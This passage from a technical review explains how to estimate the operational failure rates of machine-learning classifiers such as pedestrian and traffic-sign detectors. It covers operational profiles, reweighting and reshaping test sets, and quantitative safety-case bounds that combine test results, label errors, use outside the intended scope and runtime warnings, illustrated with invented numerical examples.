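
2. **Estimate how likely each cell is in use.** The analysts collect n operational inputs x₁ to xₙ and place a small, smooth bump K on each one. The average of these bumps is an estimate of the operational density:

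   q̂(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xⱼ)

   Integrating q̂ over cell i gives the cell's probability, Opᵢ. This technique, kernel density estimation, does not need labels for the operational inputs.

3. **Estimate the failure probability within each cell.** The analysts generate inputs inside cell i, run the classifier on them and count the outputs that differ from the cell's correct label. The proportion of wrong outputs is λᵢ.

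4. **Add up the products.**

   λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Suppose an input space has only three cells, with operational probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and failure probabilities of 0%, 2% and 15%. The overall failure probability is 0 + 0.6% + 3% = 3.6%. The plain average of the three failure probabilities is 5.7%, which would be correct only if the cells were equally likely in use. A robustness test that treats all regions of the input space alike therefore does not measure reliability.

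Reweighting the invented detector's results by day and night has the same form, with two very large cells. Small cells are better because a change within a large one, such as a move from well-lit to dark streets at night, can go unnoticed.

### How uncertain the result is

Both factors in each product are estimates, and Zhao and colleagues attach confidence levels to the total. For one cell, if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the variance of the product is

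Var(Opᵢ λᵢ) = E[Opᵢ]² Var(λᵢ) + E[λᵢ]² Var(Opᵢ) + Var(Opᵢ) Var(λᵢ)

The first term comes mainly from limited testing, and the second from limited knowledge of how the system is used. A team that separates them can see which data to collect next.

In the invented case, suppose the test set contains 900 daytime and 100 night-time pedestrians, and the city has counted 400 pedestrians on the road, 60% of them by day. The estimated miss rate is 4.6%, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. This calculation also has to account for the two shares summing to 100%. About 94% of the variance comes from the small number of night-time pedestrians in the test set, so testing more pedestrians at night would reduce the standard error, whereas counting more traffic would hardly change it.

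The standard error would be larger if the observations were not independent. Zhao warns that 2,000 related observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. A traffic count dominated by one evening's football crowd would have this problem.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, even with a perfect traffic count. The 100 night-time pedestrians each get a weight of 4, so a few chance misses among them change the result a lot. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 1,000 test pedestrians give only about as much precision as 500 drawn directly from the road. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023) found the same pattern in experiments with increasing covariate shift. Only the weighted methods continued to give conservative estimates, but their variance became large when the shift was strong.

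A profile can leave out image properties that aren't associated with the model's errors. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls the properties that are associated with errors "prediction error modifiers". Time of day is one for the invented detector, while the colour of parked cars probably isn't. A test result is biased if these modifiers have different distributions in the test and in use. The paper's estimator combines a model of the expected error for each kind of case with a model of how likely each case is to be in the test data. It is "doubly robust", meaning it remains valid in large samples if either model is correct.

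### Where the argument templates put the premise

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning* (2023) builds argument templates on the cell method. The templates break down a claim about a classifier's failure probability by following the steps of the calculation. They use Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), a notation similar to GSN. In CAE, an author can attach a side claim to a reasoning step to explain why the step is valid, but core GSN does not allow this on the arrow from a goal to a test report.

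An author could redraw this structure in GSN for the invented detector as follows:

| Statement | Node | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses fewer than 2% of pedestrians in use, with 95% confidence | Goal | The calculation and the goals below | Those listed below |
| Each cell has one correct label, and the label is known | Goal | Labelled images and the distances between classes | Cells without labelled images |
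| The estimated cell probabilities match those in operation | Goal | Operational images and the density estimate | Rare conditions and biased collection |
| The estimated failure probabilities within the cells are accurate | Goal | Tests inside each cell | Which inputs in a cell are common |
| Future use will follow the profile that produced the operational images | Assumption | None in the calculation | Seasons, new districts, changes in behaviour |

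The distributional premise is now mainly in the goal about cell probabilities. A sample of real use supports that goal, and a reviewer can examine the sample by asking where and when the team collected the images. This is considerably better than an assumption node that reads "Operational data follow the distribution of the test data". The test data no longer have to follow the operational distribution, because the profile supplies the weights.

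Part of the premise remains an assumption, because a sample taken before release cannot show how people will use the streets afterwards. The author could also make the last row a goal, but its evidence would have to come from monitoring or from limits on where and when the car may drive.

### Labels, rare conditions and changing profiles

A wrong cell label can make the computed failure probability too high or too low. Suppose a cell with an operational probability of 1% has the wrong label. If the classifier is correct there, the calculation adds one percentage point of failures that do not exist. If the classifier makes the same mistake as the label, the calculation misses one percentage point of real failures. Missed failures are a particular danger in cells with no labelled data if the analysts use the classifier's own majority output as the label.

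Testing within a cell also assumes a distribution of inputs. If the analysts draw test inputs evenly from a cell and the classifier fails in a tenth of its volume, they will estimate a failure probability of 10%. But if half of the operational inputs in that cell fall in the failing tenth, the actual failure probability is 50%. Making the cells smaller reduces the discrepancy but increases the number of cells.

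Zhao now gives this inner distribution a symbol of its own. For a task d and a group of users u, K_u(x | d) is the probability that the users express the task as the concrete input x. The failure probability becomes

Σ P(d) Σ K_u(x | d) F(x)

where the outer sum is over tasks and the inner one over the ways to express each task. The inner distribution can matter enormously for language models. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, found that changing only the format of a prompt changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That result does not give the failure rate in use, which depends on how often people choose each format.

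Rare conditions are hard to include in any profile. If a team observes 300 pedestrians and none of them is in front of a low sun, the true share of such pedestrians could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the share is 1% and the detector misses all of them, this condition alone accounts for half of the permitted 2%. A smooth density estimate may assign some probability to the empty region, but the amount depends on the bump width the analysts chose.

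With little usage data, it can be better to report a range of profiles. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of systems that combine several language models, divides the possible tasks into groups and estimates their frequencies from a usage log. It uses an imprecise Dirichlet model, which considers many prior beliefs about the frequencies instead of one. If mₖ of M logged tasks belong to group k, and the prior beliefs together carry the weight of s observations, the expected share of the group lies between

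mₖ / (M + s) and (mₖ + s) / (M + s)

For the invented detector, suppose the log contains only 20 pedestrians, 12 of them by day, and s is 2. The expected daytime share is between 54.5% and 63.6%, and the corresponding miss rate is between 4.3% and 5.1%. These ranges cover uncertainty about the prior beliefs. The team must still add sampling error, which is substantial with 20 pedestrians.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much the profile can affect computed reliability. It recalculated the reliability of two language models for three mixes of questions from two reading-comprehension tests, with one test making up 10%, about 52% or 90% of the questions. Reliability stayed fairly stable for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 but changed clearly for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o had scored 90.9% on one test and 55.2% on the other,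 so a simple weighted average would range from about 59% to 87% across these mixes. The mixes were illustrative and did not come from records of use.

The operational profile can change after any of these calculations. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) assesses a vehicle's classifier with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor considers every prior belief consistent with the earlier evidence and uses the one least favourable to the reliability claim. This handles doubt about the classifier cautiously, but the model still treats each observation as a draw from a stable operational profile. If the car moves to a district with more night-time traffic, the conservative choice of prior may not account for the change.

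Zhao proposes that each reliability claim state the system version, the conditions of use it covers and the changes that require a new assessment. In a GSN argument, these conditions could limit the assumption about future use to, say, one city and the next six months. That assumption is much easier to defend than one without an end date.

### High-dimensional images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have only 28 by 28 pixels. Even if the analysts divided each pixel's brightness into two ranges, they would have 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Most would contain visual noise that no camera will record, but the analysts cannot examine them all to find the few that matter.

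Density estimation has a similar problem. With standard kernel methods, reducing the mean squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data in two dimensions and about a million times as much in 20. A road image has millions of pixels, so no realistic amount of driving would provide enough data to estimate the density of images directly.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that scale and the shortage of labelled data are serious difficulties, and they present their remedies as compromises. For images, they train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them. They then estimate the operational density over these lists. They also evaluate a sample of small regions instead of all of them, and extrapolate to the whole.

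Compressing the images with an autoencoder makes the calculation possible, but it assumes that the compressed form preserves the conditions on which the detector's errors depend. An autoencoder learns to reproduce an image as a whole, and a distant pedestrian may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Two street scenes could therefore have almost the same compressed form even though one contains a pedestrian whom the detector misses. The estimated profile would treat the scenes as equivalent, and the calculation would lose a difference that is critical to safety. A team would need separate evidence to support the assumption.

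The experiments range from synthetic two-dimensional data, where the analysts can evaluate every cell, to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image benchmarks. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning* adds case studies with simulated underwater vehicles and physical ground vehicles. The benchmarks can show whether the calculation works, but not whether a profile is correct, because they have no operational setting and the profile has to come from the dataset itself. The ground vehicle study is closer to the road case because its images come from real cameras.

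For a pedestrian detector, a practical compromise is to group inputs into a few dozen conditions that engineers can name and count, such as lighting, distance and partial concealment. Herd and colleagues' weighted situations, described earlier, are an example. The groups are far too large to guarantee that the detector behaves uniformly within each one, but traffic counts can provide evidence of how often each occurs.

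### Removing images until the test set resembles operation

Counting conditions on the road requires a person or program to recognise them. In *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023) use the neural network's internal activity instead. They aim to recompute a safety performance indicator, such as a miss rate, when the operational images are unlabelled and privacy rules or technical limits may prevent the team from storing them.

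While the network operates, the car records histograms of the activation values of selected neurons. It does not need to keep the images. The team makes the same histograms for its labelled test set. Let oᵢⱼ be the share of operational images for which the activation of neuron i falls in bin j, and let tᵢⱼ be the corresponding share of test images. Cheng and colleagues call the two sets ε-portion similar if

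−ε ≤ oᵢⱼ − tᵢⱼ ≤ ε

for every neuron and every bin. To choose a range for the bins, they start from the smallest and largest permitted pixel values and calculate conservative limits on what each neuron can output. They also consider a similarity measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare distributions, but it contains a logarithm that prevents a linear formulation and causes trouble with empty bins.

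If the sets are not similar, the next task is to remove as few test images as possible until they are. This is easy for a single neuron, but with several neurons, removing an image to correct one histogram may distort another, so the images to remove have to be chosen together.

Cheng and colleagues therefore formulate the selection as a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable bₖ equals 1 if test image k is removed and 0 if it stays. With T test images, of which Tᵢⱼ fall in bin j for neuron i, the program is:

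minimise Σ bₖ, subject to −ε ≤ oᵢⱼ − (Tᵢⱼ − Σ′ bₖ) / (T − Σ bₖ) ≤ ε

The sum marked Σ′ includes only the images in bin j for neuron i. The fraction is the share of the remaining images that fall in that bin. Multiplying both inequalities by T − Σ bₖ removes the fraction and leaves linear constraints that standard software can solve. The team then recalculates the safety indicator on the remaining images.

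### From 1.9% to 4.6%

Suppose the invented test set has 10,000 pedestrians, each in a separate image, with 9,000 by day and 1,000 at night. One neuron has a high activation in daylight and a low one in darkness. In the neuron's histogram from the road, 60% of activations are high and 40% are low.

To match the operational split between day and night exactly, the program removes 7,500 daytime images, leaving 1,500 by day and 1,000 at night. If the removed images are typical of the daytime set, the detector misses 15 of the remaining daytime pedestrians and 100 of those at night. The recomputed miss rate, which requires no labels for operational images, is 115 out of 2,500, or 4.6%, instead of 1.9%.

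The tolerance biases the miss rate slightly towards the original test result, which in this case is the unsafe direction. The program removes as few images as it can, so it stops as soon as it reaches the edge of the permitted range. With ε at 0.01, the night-time share of the remaining images would be about 39%, and the miss rate would be 4.5%.

The choice of images can matter much more. The optimisation does not distinguish between daytime images that fall in the same bins. The original set contains 90 missed daytime pedestrians, and the 1,500 remaining images could include anywhere from none to all of them, so the recomputed rate could be anywhere from 4.0% to 7.6%. A team can avoid this by choosing at random among equivalent images and repeating the calculation, or by keeping every image and giving it a weight.

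*Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) describes an earlier method that is closer to the random approach. The method groups test and production data into clusters, compares how often each cluster occurs in the two sets, and resamples the test set to match. It needs the production inputs themselves, whereas Cheng's method needs only histograms.

Those histograms don't show how often activations occur together. Suppose 40% of pedestrians on the road appear at night and 50% are distant, and the detector misses 20% of distant pedestrians at night but 1% of all others. If distance and time of day are unrelated, 20% of pedestrians are both distant and seen at night, and the overall miss rate is 4.8%. If all pedestrians at night are distant, the rate is 8.6%. A neuron that responds to darkness and another that responds to distance would each have the same histogram in both cases.

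### The MNIST trial

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, using 20 neurons near the output of a digit classifier. They built a test set in which the digits 7, 8 and 9 each made up around 20% of the images, and a simulated operational set of 5,300 images with far fewer of those digits. They set ε to 0.01 and gave the program between 7,000 and 20,000 removable images to choose from. Finding the smallest set to remove usually took less than 15 minutes on a laptop.

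In most of the experiments, reshaping the test set brought its mix of digits closer to the operational mix. The program had no access to the operational labels, so the neuron histograms contained useful information about the mix.

The trial changed the class frequencies, which is a label shift. If each image has only one correct digit, the change can also count as a covariate shift, because the correct answer for each image stays the same. For a pedestrian detector, some changes are harder to recognise from the output neurons, such as a move from lit to unlit streets within the same class.

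Cheng and colleagues evaluated how closely the class mixes matched but did not report a recomputed safety indicator. A closer match would plausibly improve the estimate, but the error rate also depends on which examples of each digit remain. The natural next experiment is to compare the error rate on the reshaped set with the true error rate on the operational set, which they already have labels for. Cheng and colleagues note that the optimisation must become much faster for larger problems.

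### Changed labels and missing inputs

The recomputed 4.6% holds only if the detector misses the remaining test images as often as it misses operational images with similar activations. A change in the correct labels breaks this condition. If the safety team decides that riders of electric scooters count as pedestrians, as in the earlier example, the road images, activations and histograms stay the same, and the test images keep their old labels. If scooter riders make up 5% of the enlarged pedestrian group and the detector misses all of them, the true miss rate at the operational mix of day and night is 9.4%, but the method still gives 4.6%.

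*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without new labels commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. It addresses cases where the population changes and data quality deteriorates at the same time. For example, a dirty camera lens could darken daytime images enough to produce activations typical of night. The reshaped test set would then contain more night-time pedestrians, although the actual problem is the dirt.

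Removing images also cannot add a condition that the test set lacks. Suppose 5% of pedestrians on the road appear in front of a low sun and the test set has no such images. If low-sun images fall in their own bin for some neuron, that bin's operational share is 5% and its test share is zero, whatever the program removes. With ε at 0.01, the problem then has no solution, so the team at least learns that it needs new data.

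There is no warning if the low-sun images produce the same activations as ordinary daytime ones, or if their share is below the tolerance. If their share were 1% and the system missed every pedestrian in them, the true miss rate would be about 5.6% instead of 4.6%. Reweighting can't correct for this either, because a count of zero stays zero under any weight. A safety bound would need a separate allowance for such inputs, like the term that an argument from Fraunhofer includes for use outside the intended scope.

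Labelling a modest amount of operational data can expose many of these errors. If the recomputed 4.6% is correct, a random sample of 300 pedestrians from the road should contain about 14 the detector missed, with a standard deviation of about 4. If the true rate is 9.4%, the sample should contain about 28. The sample must come from all the recorded images, including those in which the detector found nobody, and people must label it by the current rule. Zhao recommends a similar check for operational profiles, judging each profile by how well it helps predict failures in later use.

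## Fraunhofer's quantitative argument: separate terms for testing, data quality and scope

Reweighting cannot supply a failure rate for inputs missing from the test set, such as pedestrians in front of a low sun. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering therefore give such inputs a separate term. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) combine test results, errors in the test data, use outside the intended scope, and warnings that the system gives while it runs into one bound on the probability of a dangerous failure.

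Kläs and colleagues object that arguments for a numerical safety target rely on failure rates from statistical testing and treat everything else in words, if at all. Under AMLAS, for example, teams justify and document any discrepancy between their data and the data requirements. Kläs and colleagues found no earlier proposal that estimated the size of such deficits and included them in the performance figure. Ignoring use outside the scope, or wrong labels in the test data, leads to an overestimate of safety. Leaving out runtime warnings leads to an underestimate, so an acceptable system may seem to miss its target.

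### Two criteria for acceptable risk

The 2022 argument develops one of the two branches of a structure that the group had proposed a year earlier. Both branches support the claim that a component is sufficiently safe. The first is meant to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that developers have taken every safety measure whose benefit justifies its cost. The second is meant to show that the component meets a fixed numerical target, which might come from a comparison with existing death rates or from the expectation that automated vehicles cause fewer crashes than human drivers.

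Neither branch is enough alone. A state-of-the-art program might misread one stop sign in 200. That may be the best anyone can reasonably achieve, but a car that regularly ignores other drivers' right of way is still unsafe. Conversely, a safety warning that improves on having none may have a very lenient target that developers could meet with little effort, but ALARP would still require them to reduce the risk further.

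The group assigns evidence to the branches by phase of development. Building and analysing a model can remove faults but does not measure how often the remaining faults will cause failures, so these phases support only the ALARP branch. The numerical branch uses evidence from specification, testing and operation, and it contains the distributional premise.

### The claims beneath the numerical target

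Kläs and colleagues draw a tree of claims without committing themselves to GSN. Their poster, *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components* (2022), gives the wording of each claim. In GSN, every entry below would be a goal:

- The component meets its numerical safety target.
  - The target and the required confidence level follow from the safety target for the whole system.
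  - The probability of a dangerous failure without a warning is below the target, at that confidence level.
    - *Specification:* the estimate accounts for use outside the target application scope.
      - The scope has an appropriate definition.
      - The estimated probability of use outside it is dependable.
    - *Testing:* the estimate accounts for the test results.
      - The team applied and analysed the tests correctly.
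      - The estimated failure probability is dependable.
      - The estimate allows for deficits in the test data.
        - The data are new to the component.
        - The inputs are representative of the scope.
        - The estimate allows for wrong labels, and the estimated share of wrong labels is dependable.
    - *Operation:* the estimate accounts for warnings.
      - The estimated probability of detecting dangerous failures is dependable.
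      - The estimated probability of detecting use outside the scope is dependable.

The argument splits the distributional premise between three of these claims. If the inputs are representative, p(x) is the same in the test data and in the scope, and if the labels are correct, p(y | x) is the same too. Together, these two claims make the joint distribution the same within the scope. The third claim covers use outside the scope, where the system has left that population. An author who follows this structure has to offer evidence for all three parts and cannot put the premise in a context node or an assumption node.

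The claim about the target can also contain a premise about frequency, as the stop-sign example in AMLAS did. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* assumes that an aircraft meets two airport "No Entry" signs per flight. It therefore halves the limit for the component that recognises them, from 4 failures in 10,000 flights to 2 in 10,000 for each sign. If aircraft met four signs per flight, the limit for each sign would be 1 in 10,000.

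### Deriving the bound

Kläs and colleagues use a running example of a program that looks for stop signs on public streets in Germany. A safety violation occurs if the program misses a stop sign and does not mark its answer as doubtful. The probability of a violation must be at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence.

Let F be the event that the model misses the sign, and T the event that the input lies within the scope. The law of total probability gives

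P(F) = P(F | T) P(T) + P(F | not T) P(not T)

Write f for P(F | T), the failure probability within the scope, and o for P(not T), the probability of being outside it. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst and set P(F | not T) to 1. The result is

P(F) ≤ f(1 − o) + o

As an invented illustration, suppose that testing supports an upper bound of 0.1% on f, and that o is 0.5%. The bound is then

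0.1% × 99.5% + 0.5% = 0.5995%

or about 0.6%. Use outside the scope contributes five-sixths of it. Even a model that never failed within the scope would have a bound of 0.5%, whereas halving o would reduce the total to about 0.35%. A team with these figures would gain far more by restricting where people use the system than by improving the model.

Warnings reduce both parts. Let d be the probability that the system detects a failure within the scope, and e the probability that it detects use outside the scope. A violation requires a failure without a warning, so its probability is at most

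f(1 − o)(1 − d) + o(1 − e)

The first part of the published formula, f(1 − o − d), should be the product f(1 − o)(1 − d), which is higher by f × o × d. In the stop-sign example, the difference is only 0.00003 percentage points.

Wrong labels affect f itself. Let f′ be the failure probability according to the labels in the test data, and w the probability that a label is wrong. An image that is hard to label is probably also hard for the model, so Kläs and colleagues again take the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a real failure:

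f ≤ f′ + w

The table shows how these terms change the highest failure bound from testing that still lets the component meet its 0.2% target. Each row adds a term to the row above.

| Terms in the argument | Correct labels | 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 0.05% chance of being outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Detection of at least 30% of failures within the scope | 0.21% | 0.11% |
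| Detection of 49.5% of use outside the scope | 0.25% | 0.15% |

In a test with 100,000 stop signs, the first row allows fewer than 149 misses if the labels are perfect and fewer than 64 if 0.1% of them may be wrong. So a label error rate that many teams would consider excellent uses up half of the target. The poster cites research on label errors in well-known test sets as a reason to doubt that reasonable effort will make such errors negligible.

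### What evidence each term needs

| Term | Expected evidence | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Safety analysis of the whole system, for example with fault trees | Before release |
| f′, failures according to the test labels | A statistical test on new, representative data, with an upper confidence bound | Before release |
| w, wrong labels | Agreement between several labellers, or repeated labelling | Before release |
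| o, use outside the scope | Records of earlier use, the rate at which the environment changes, and expert judgement | Before release, for a stated time after it |
| d, detected failures | The share of test failures that the system flags, with a lower confidence bound | Measured before release, for a mechanism that works after it |
| e, detected use outside the scope | Data and expert judgement about measurable limits, such as the car's position | Estimated before release, for a mechanism that works after it |

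All of these figures come from before release, including the two for mechanisms that act in operation. In the stop-sign example, the system flags 85 of about 200 failures in the test sample, or 42.5%. With so few failures, the lower confidence bound is about 30%.

The term o grows with time, because streets change and road authorities redesign signs. Kläs and colleagues therefore estimate it as a function of time, so the argument holds only for a limited period. If testing had produced a failure bound of 0.12%, with correct labels and no warnings, the component would meet its target until o reached about 0.08%. After that, the team would need a new test or a narrower scope.

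### Proportions inside the scope

The claim that test inputs are representative of the scope has a definite meaning only if the scope has a distribution. The group's definitions differ on this point. Kläs and colleagues treat the target application scope as another name for the operational design domain (ODD), which lists conditions without frequencies. "Public streets in Germany", for example, has no distribution until someone specifies the traffic. An earlier overview, *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018), describes an application scope as a statistical population with limits in time, space and subject. Its example is all valid traffic signs in Germany as passenger cars perceived them in 2016. That population has a distribution, since cars pass some signs much more often than others.

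The invented pedestrian detector, for example, stays within its scope when the daytime share of pedestrians falls from 90% to 60%. With o at zero, perfect labels and no warnings, the formula gives a miss rate of 1.9%, but the true rate is 4.6%. The representativeness claim is false, and a reviewer with traffic counts could point this out, but the formula has no term for the size of the error. Kläs and colleagues quantify only label errors and leave biased and incomplete data sets to later work.

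A worst-case term for proportions would be simple but too loose to be of much use. The error rate can rise by at most the share of inputs that shifts from one condition to another. For the detector, the share of pedestrians who appear at night rises by 30 percentage points, so the bound would be 1.9% + 30% = 31.9%, nearly seven times the true rate. Measuring the failure rate in each condition and weighting the rates by an estimated operational profile works much better.

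This weighting can be used within the Fraunhofer formula. With f at 4.6% and a 0.5% chance of being outside the scope, the detector's bound is about 5.1%. The scope term also fills a gap in the situation-based method of Herd and colleagues, who work at a different Fraunhofer institute. They acknowledge that their weighted total does not account for conditions that nobody has encountered or thought of.

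The test images must also be independent, or the confidence bound is too optimistic. Kläs and colleagues mention correlated data as a threat, but their argument has no claim that addresses it. Suppose the 100,000 images show 10,000 stop signs in ten frames each, and the component misses 14 of the signs in all ten frames. The 140 misses are below the limit of 149, so the component appears to pass. If each sign is counted once, 14 misses in 10,000 give an upper bound of about 0.34% at the same confidence level, and the component fails.

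### Recognising when the system has left its scope

The easiest limits to monitor are those that a sensor can measure directly. Members of the group had already developed "uncertainty wrappers", programs that surround a model and estimate how uncertain each output is. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes one for traffic-sign recognition that compares the car's GPS position with the boundaries of the scope. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of all use outside the scope occurs abroad and that GPS detects 99% of those cases, which gives the 49.5% in the table.

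GPS cannot detect that Germany has redesigned its stop sign. Kläs counts such a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, called concept shift, as use outside the scope, and notes that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. The term o therefore has to cover concept shift as well as border crossings, and a team has to estimate the contribution of concept shift from how often the rules change.

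More advanced detectors look for inputs unlike the test data. Kläs and colleagues recommend using them only as a last line of defence and leaving them out of the calculation. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm on inputs from within the scope, but they cannot measure how often it correctly raises an alarm, because they have no representative sample from outside the scope. In the illustration with a 0.6% bound, a team that assumed a detection rate of 90% would reduce the bound to about 0.15%, but almost all of the improvement would depend on a number without evidence.

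The estimate of o is the weakest figure in the argument. Kläs and colleagues say that teams usually cannot derive it from statistics alone, so they ask experts for a sufficiently pessimistic estimate. In the illustration, o is the largest term in the sum, yet it would depend on expert judgement, while 100,000 test images support the smallest term. If the experts say 0.5% and the true figure is 1%, the bound should be 1.1% instead of 0.6%.

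Restrictions on use can make the judgement easier. A related proposal, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), singles out assumptions that no other component can guarantee and that therefore limit how people may use the product. A manufacturer that disables the stop-sign function outside Germany has a much stronger case for a small value of o than one that relies on drivers' habits.

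Wrappers also respond to conditions within the scope. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes a decision tree that divides the scope into areas of similar uncertainty. For the pedestrian detector, such a tree could assign every night-time image a failure probability of 10%, and this figure would stay valid if night-time images became more common. The wrapper must still measure the conditions correctly. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of measurement mistakes by assigning some of their clear-day results to fog at dawn or dusk. Even a small amount of misassignment visibly raised the estimated performance in fog, because they had so few genuine fog results.

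### Whether the terms can be added

Splitting a probability into cases within and outside the scope is exact, so the sum does not require the two kinds of failure to be independent. Mistakes can still arise in the conditional probabilities. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises an example in ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without a technical fault, for using conditional probabilities incorrectly. The paper proposes a bound based on Bonferroni's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

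The Fraunhofer calculation has a small flaw, which follows from the same inequality. Kläs and colleagues state the final bound at 99.99% confidence, the level they also use for the individual estimates. If five estimates each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 0.05%, so the combined bound is guaranteed only at 99.95% confidence. Requiring 99.998% confidence for each estimate would correct this, but for o that figure would express the experts' caution rather than a statistical result.

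The label term must refer to the same images as the failure rate, namely those that really show a stop sign. Suppose that 0.1% of all images have wrong labels and that 1% of all images show a stop sign. If all the wrong labels were on stop sign images, 10% of those images would be mislabelled, and a test that selected images by label would leave out that 10%.

It is also unclear whether runtime warnings catch the failures that wrong labels hide. The 2022 paper's calculation applies the detection rate to these failures too, although the team measured that rate only on failures that the labels revealed. The poster's formula doesn't apply the rate to hidden failures, so it is safer to use. With the figures in the last row of the table, it lowers the permitted test bound from 0.15% to about 0.11%.

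### Later use and criticism

Kläs and colleagues planned to try the structure on real applications. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, working with researchers from York and the machine-tool maker TRUMPF, took a step in that direction in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023). They built a software framework in which data scientists can record claims and generate evidence for them, and they reused the three claims about test data. Their worked example searches a set of traffic-sign images for labels that are probably wrong, so that people can check and correct them. Correcting the labels reduces w and supports the ALARP branch, but it does not provide the estimate of remaining wrong labels that the numerical branch needs.

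Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), who include Rasmus Adler from the Fraunhofer group, explain why the group departed from AMLAS. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, a paper on AI in industrial machinery, they object that AMLAS divides a claim of sufficient safety into claims about sufficient data and a sufficiently correct model. How good the data must be depends on how good the model is, so nobody can judge these claims separately. The group's numerical terms make the trade-off explicit: a team that reduces label errors by 0.05 percentage points can accept a test failure rate 0.05 points higher.

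Wolny and colleagues also report that researchers have not agreed on an argument structure, and that no detailed safety case for AI in machinery is available yet. They suggest starting with a few closely supervised machines, using field data to check the assumptions, and relaxing supervision as the evidence grows. The estimate of o would be a good assumption to check first. If o is 0.5%, a random sample of 2,000 uses should contain about 10 outside the scope. If people who know the current rules find 30, the team has to revise the largest term in its bound.

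## Traffic-sign recognition: an assumption with a degree of belief

The bound from Kläs and colleagues counts every use outside the scope as a failure. In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) replace this worst case with a claim about how the system behaves when its assumptions fail. They also attach a degree of belief to the assumptions, so an assumption node in their GSN argument contains a number that affects confidence in the top goal. In their traffic-sign example, the number comes from expert judgement, and the assumption does not cover how often each permitted condition occurs.

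### Sufficiency and resilience

A safety contract promises that guarantees G hold whenever assumptions A hold. It does not state how likely A is, or what happens if A is false. Ordinary probability theory needs both to work out how likely G is:

P(G) = P(A) P(G | A) + P(not A) P(G | not A)

As an invented illustration, suppose the assumptions hold with a probability of 0.9. The system meets its requirements with a probability of 0.95 if they hold and 0.3 if they do not. Then

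P(G) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885

The probability of failure is 11.5%. This is more than twice the 5% implied by an argument that omits A, which would give a result of 0.95.

Herd and colleagues turn the two conditional probabilities into goals. The sufficiency claim is that the system meets its requirements when the assumptions hold, and the resilience claim is that it copes when they do not. The four possible outcomes correspond to the four types of scenario in ISO 21448, the standard on hazards without a technical fault. With the invented figures, their probabilities are:

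| | Requirements met | Requirements not met |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | Known safe: 85.5% | Known unsafe: 4.5% |
| Assumptions fail | Unknown safe: 3% | Unknown unsafe: 7% |

Most of the failure probability comes from the one case in ten where the assumptions fail. A model that made no errors when the assumptions held would remove 4.5 percentage points of it, while a monitor that raised the success rate under failed assumptions from 30% to 90% would remove 6. The word "unknown" is a little misleading here, since engineers may know that a camera sometimes gets dirty.

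In the GSN diagram, the assumptions are attached to the top goal, but the resilience goal beneath it has its own assumption node stating that they are false. Under SCSC's rules, an assumption attached to a goal also applies to everything below that goal, so the resilience goal inherits assumptions that contradict its own. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't strictly follow the notation and suggest a wording that would comply better.

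### Uncertainty that more testing cannot remove

The account of uncertainty behind this work comes from Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. They use the first four levels of a hierarchy by the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to the invented pedestrian detector, these levels look like this:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
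| 1 | Chance events | Whether the detector will find the next pedestrian |
| 2 | The estimate of a probability | How far the true miss rate in test conditions is from 1.9% |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | Whether the test set has the right share of night-time pedestrians |
| 4 | How the world produces the outcomes | Whether time of day is the right property to count at all |

A confidence interval covers the first two levels. It depends on the assumption that the test inputs are independent draws from the operational distribution, and doubts about that assumption belong to levels 3 and 4. In Burton and Herd's view, quantification becomes harder towards the top of the hierarchy, until only qualitative judgement remains.

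They also add a distribution of inputs within the ODD, which the 2019 version of the contract lacked, and acknowledge that nobody can characterise it perfectly for a system such as a self-driving car. Their estimate of the failure rate treats all inputs as equally likely, and they warn that this may not be true.

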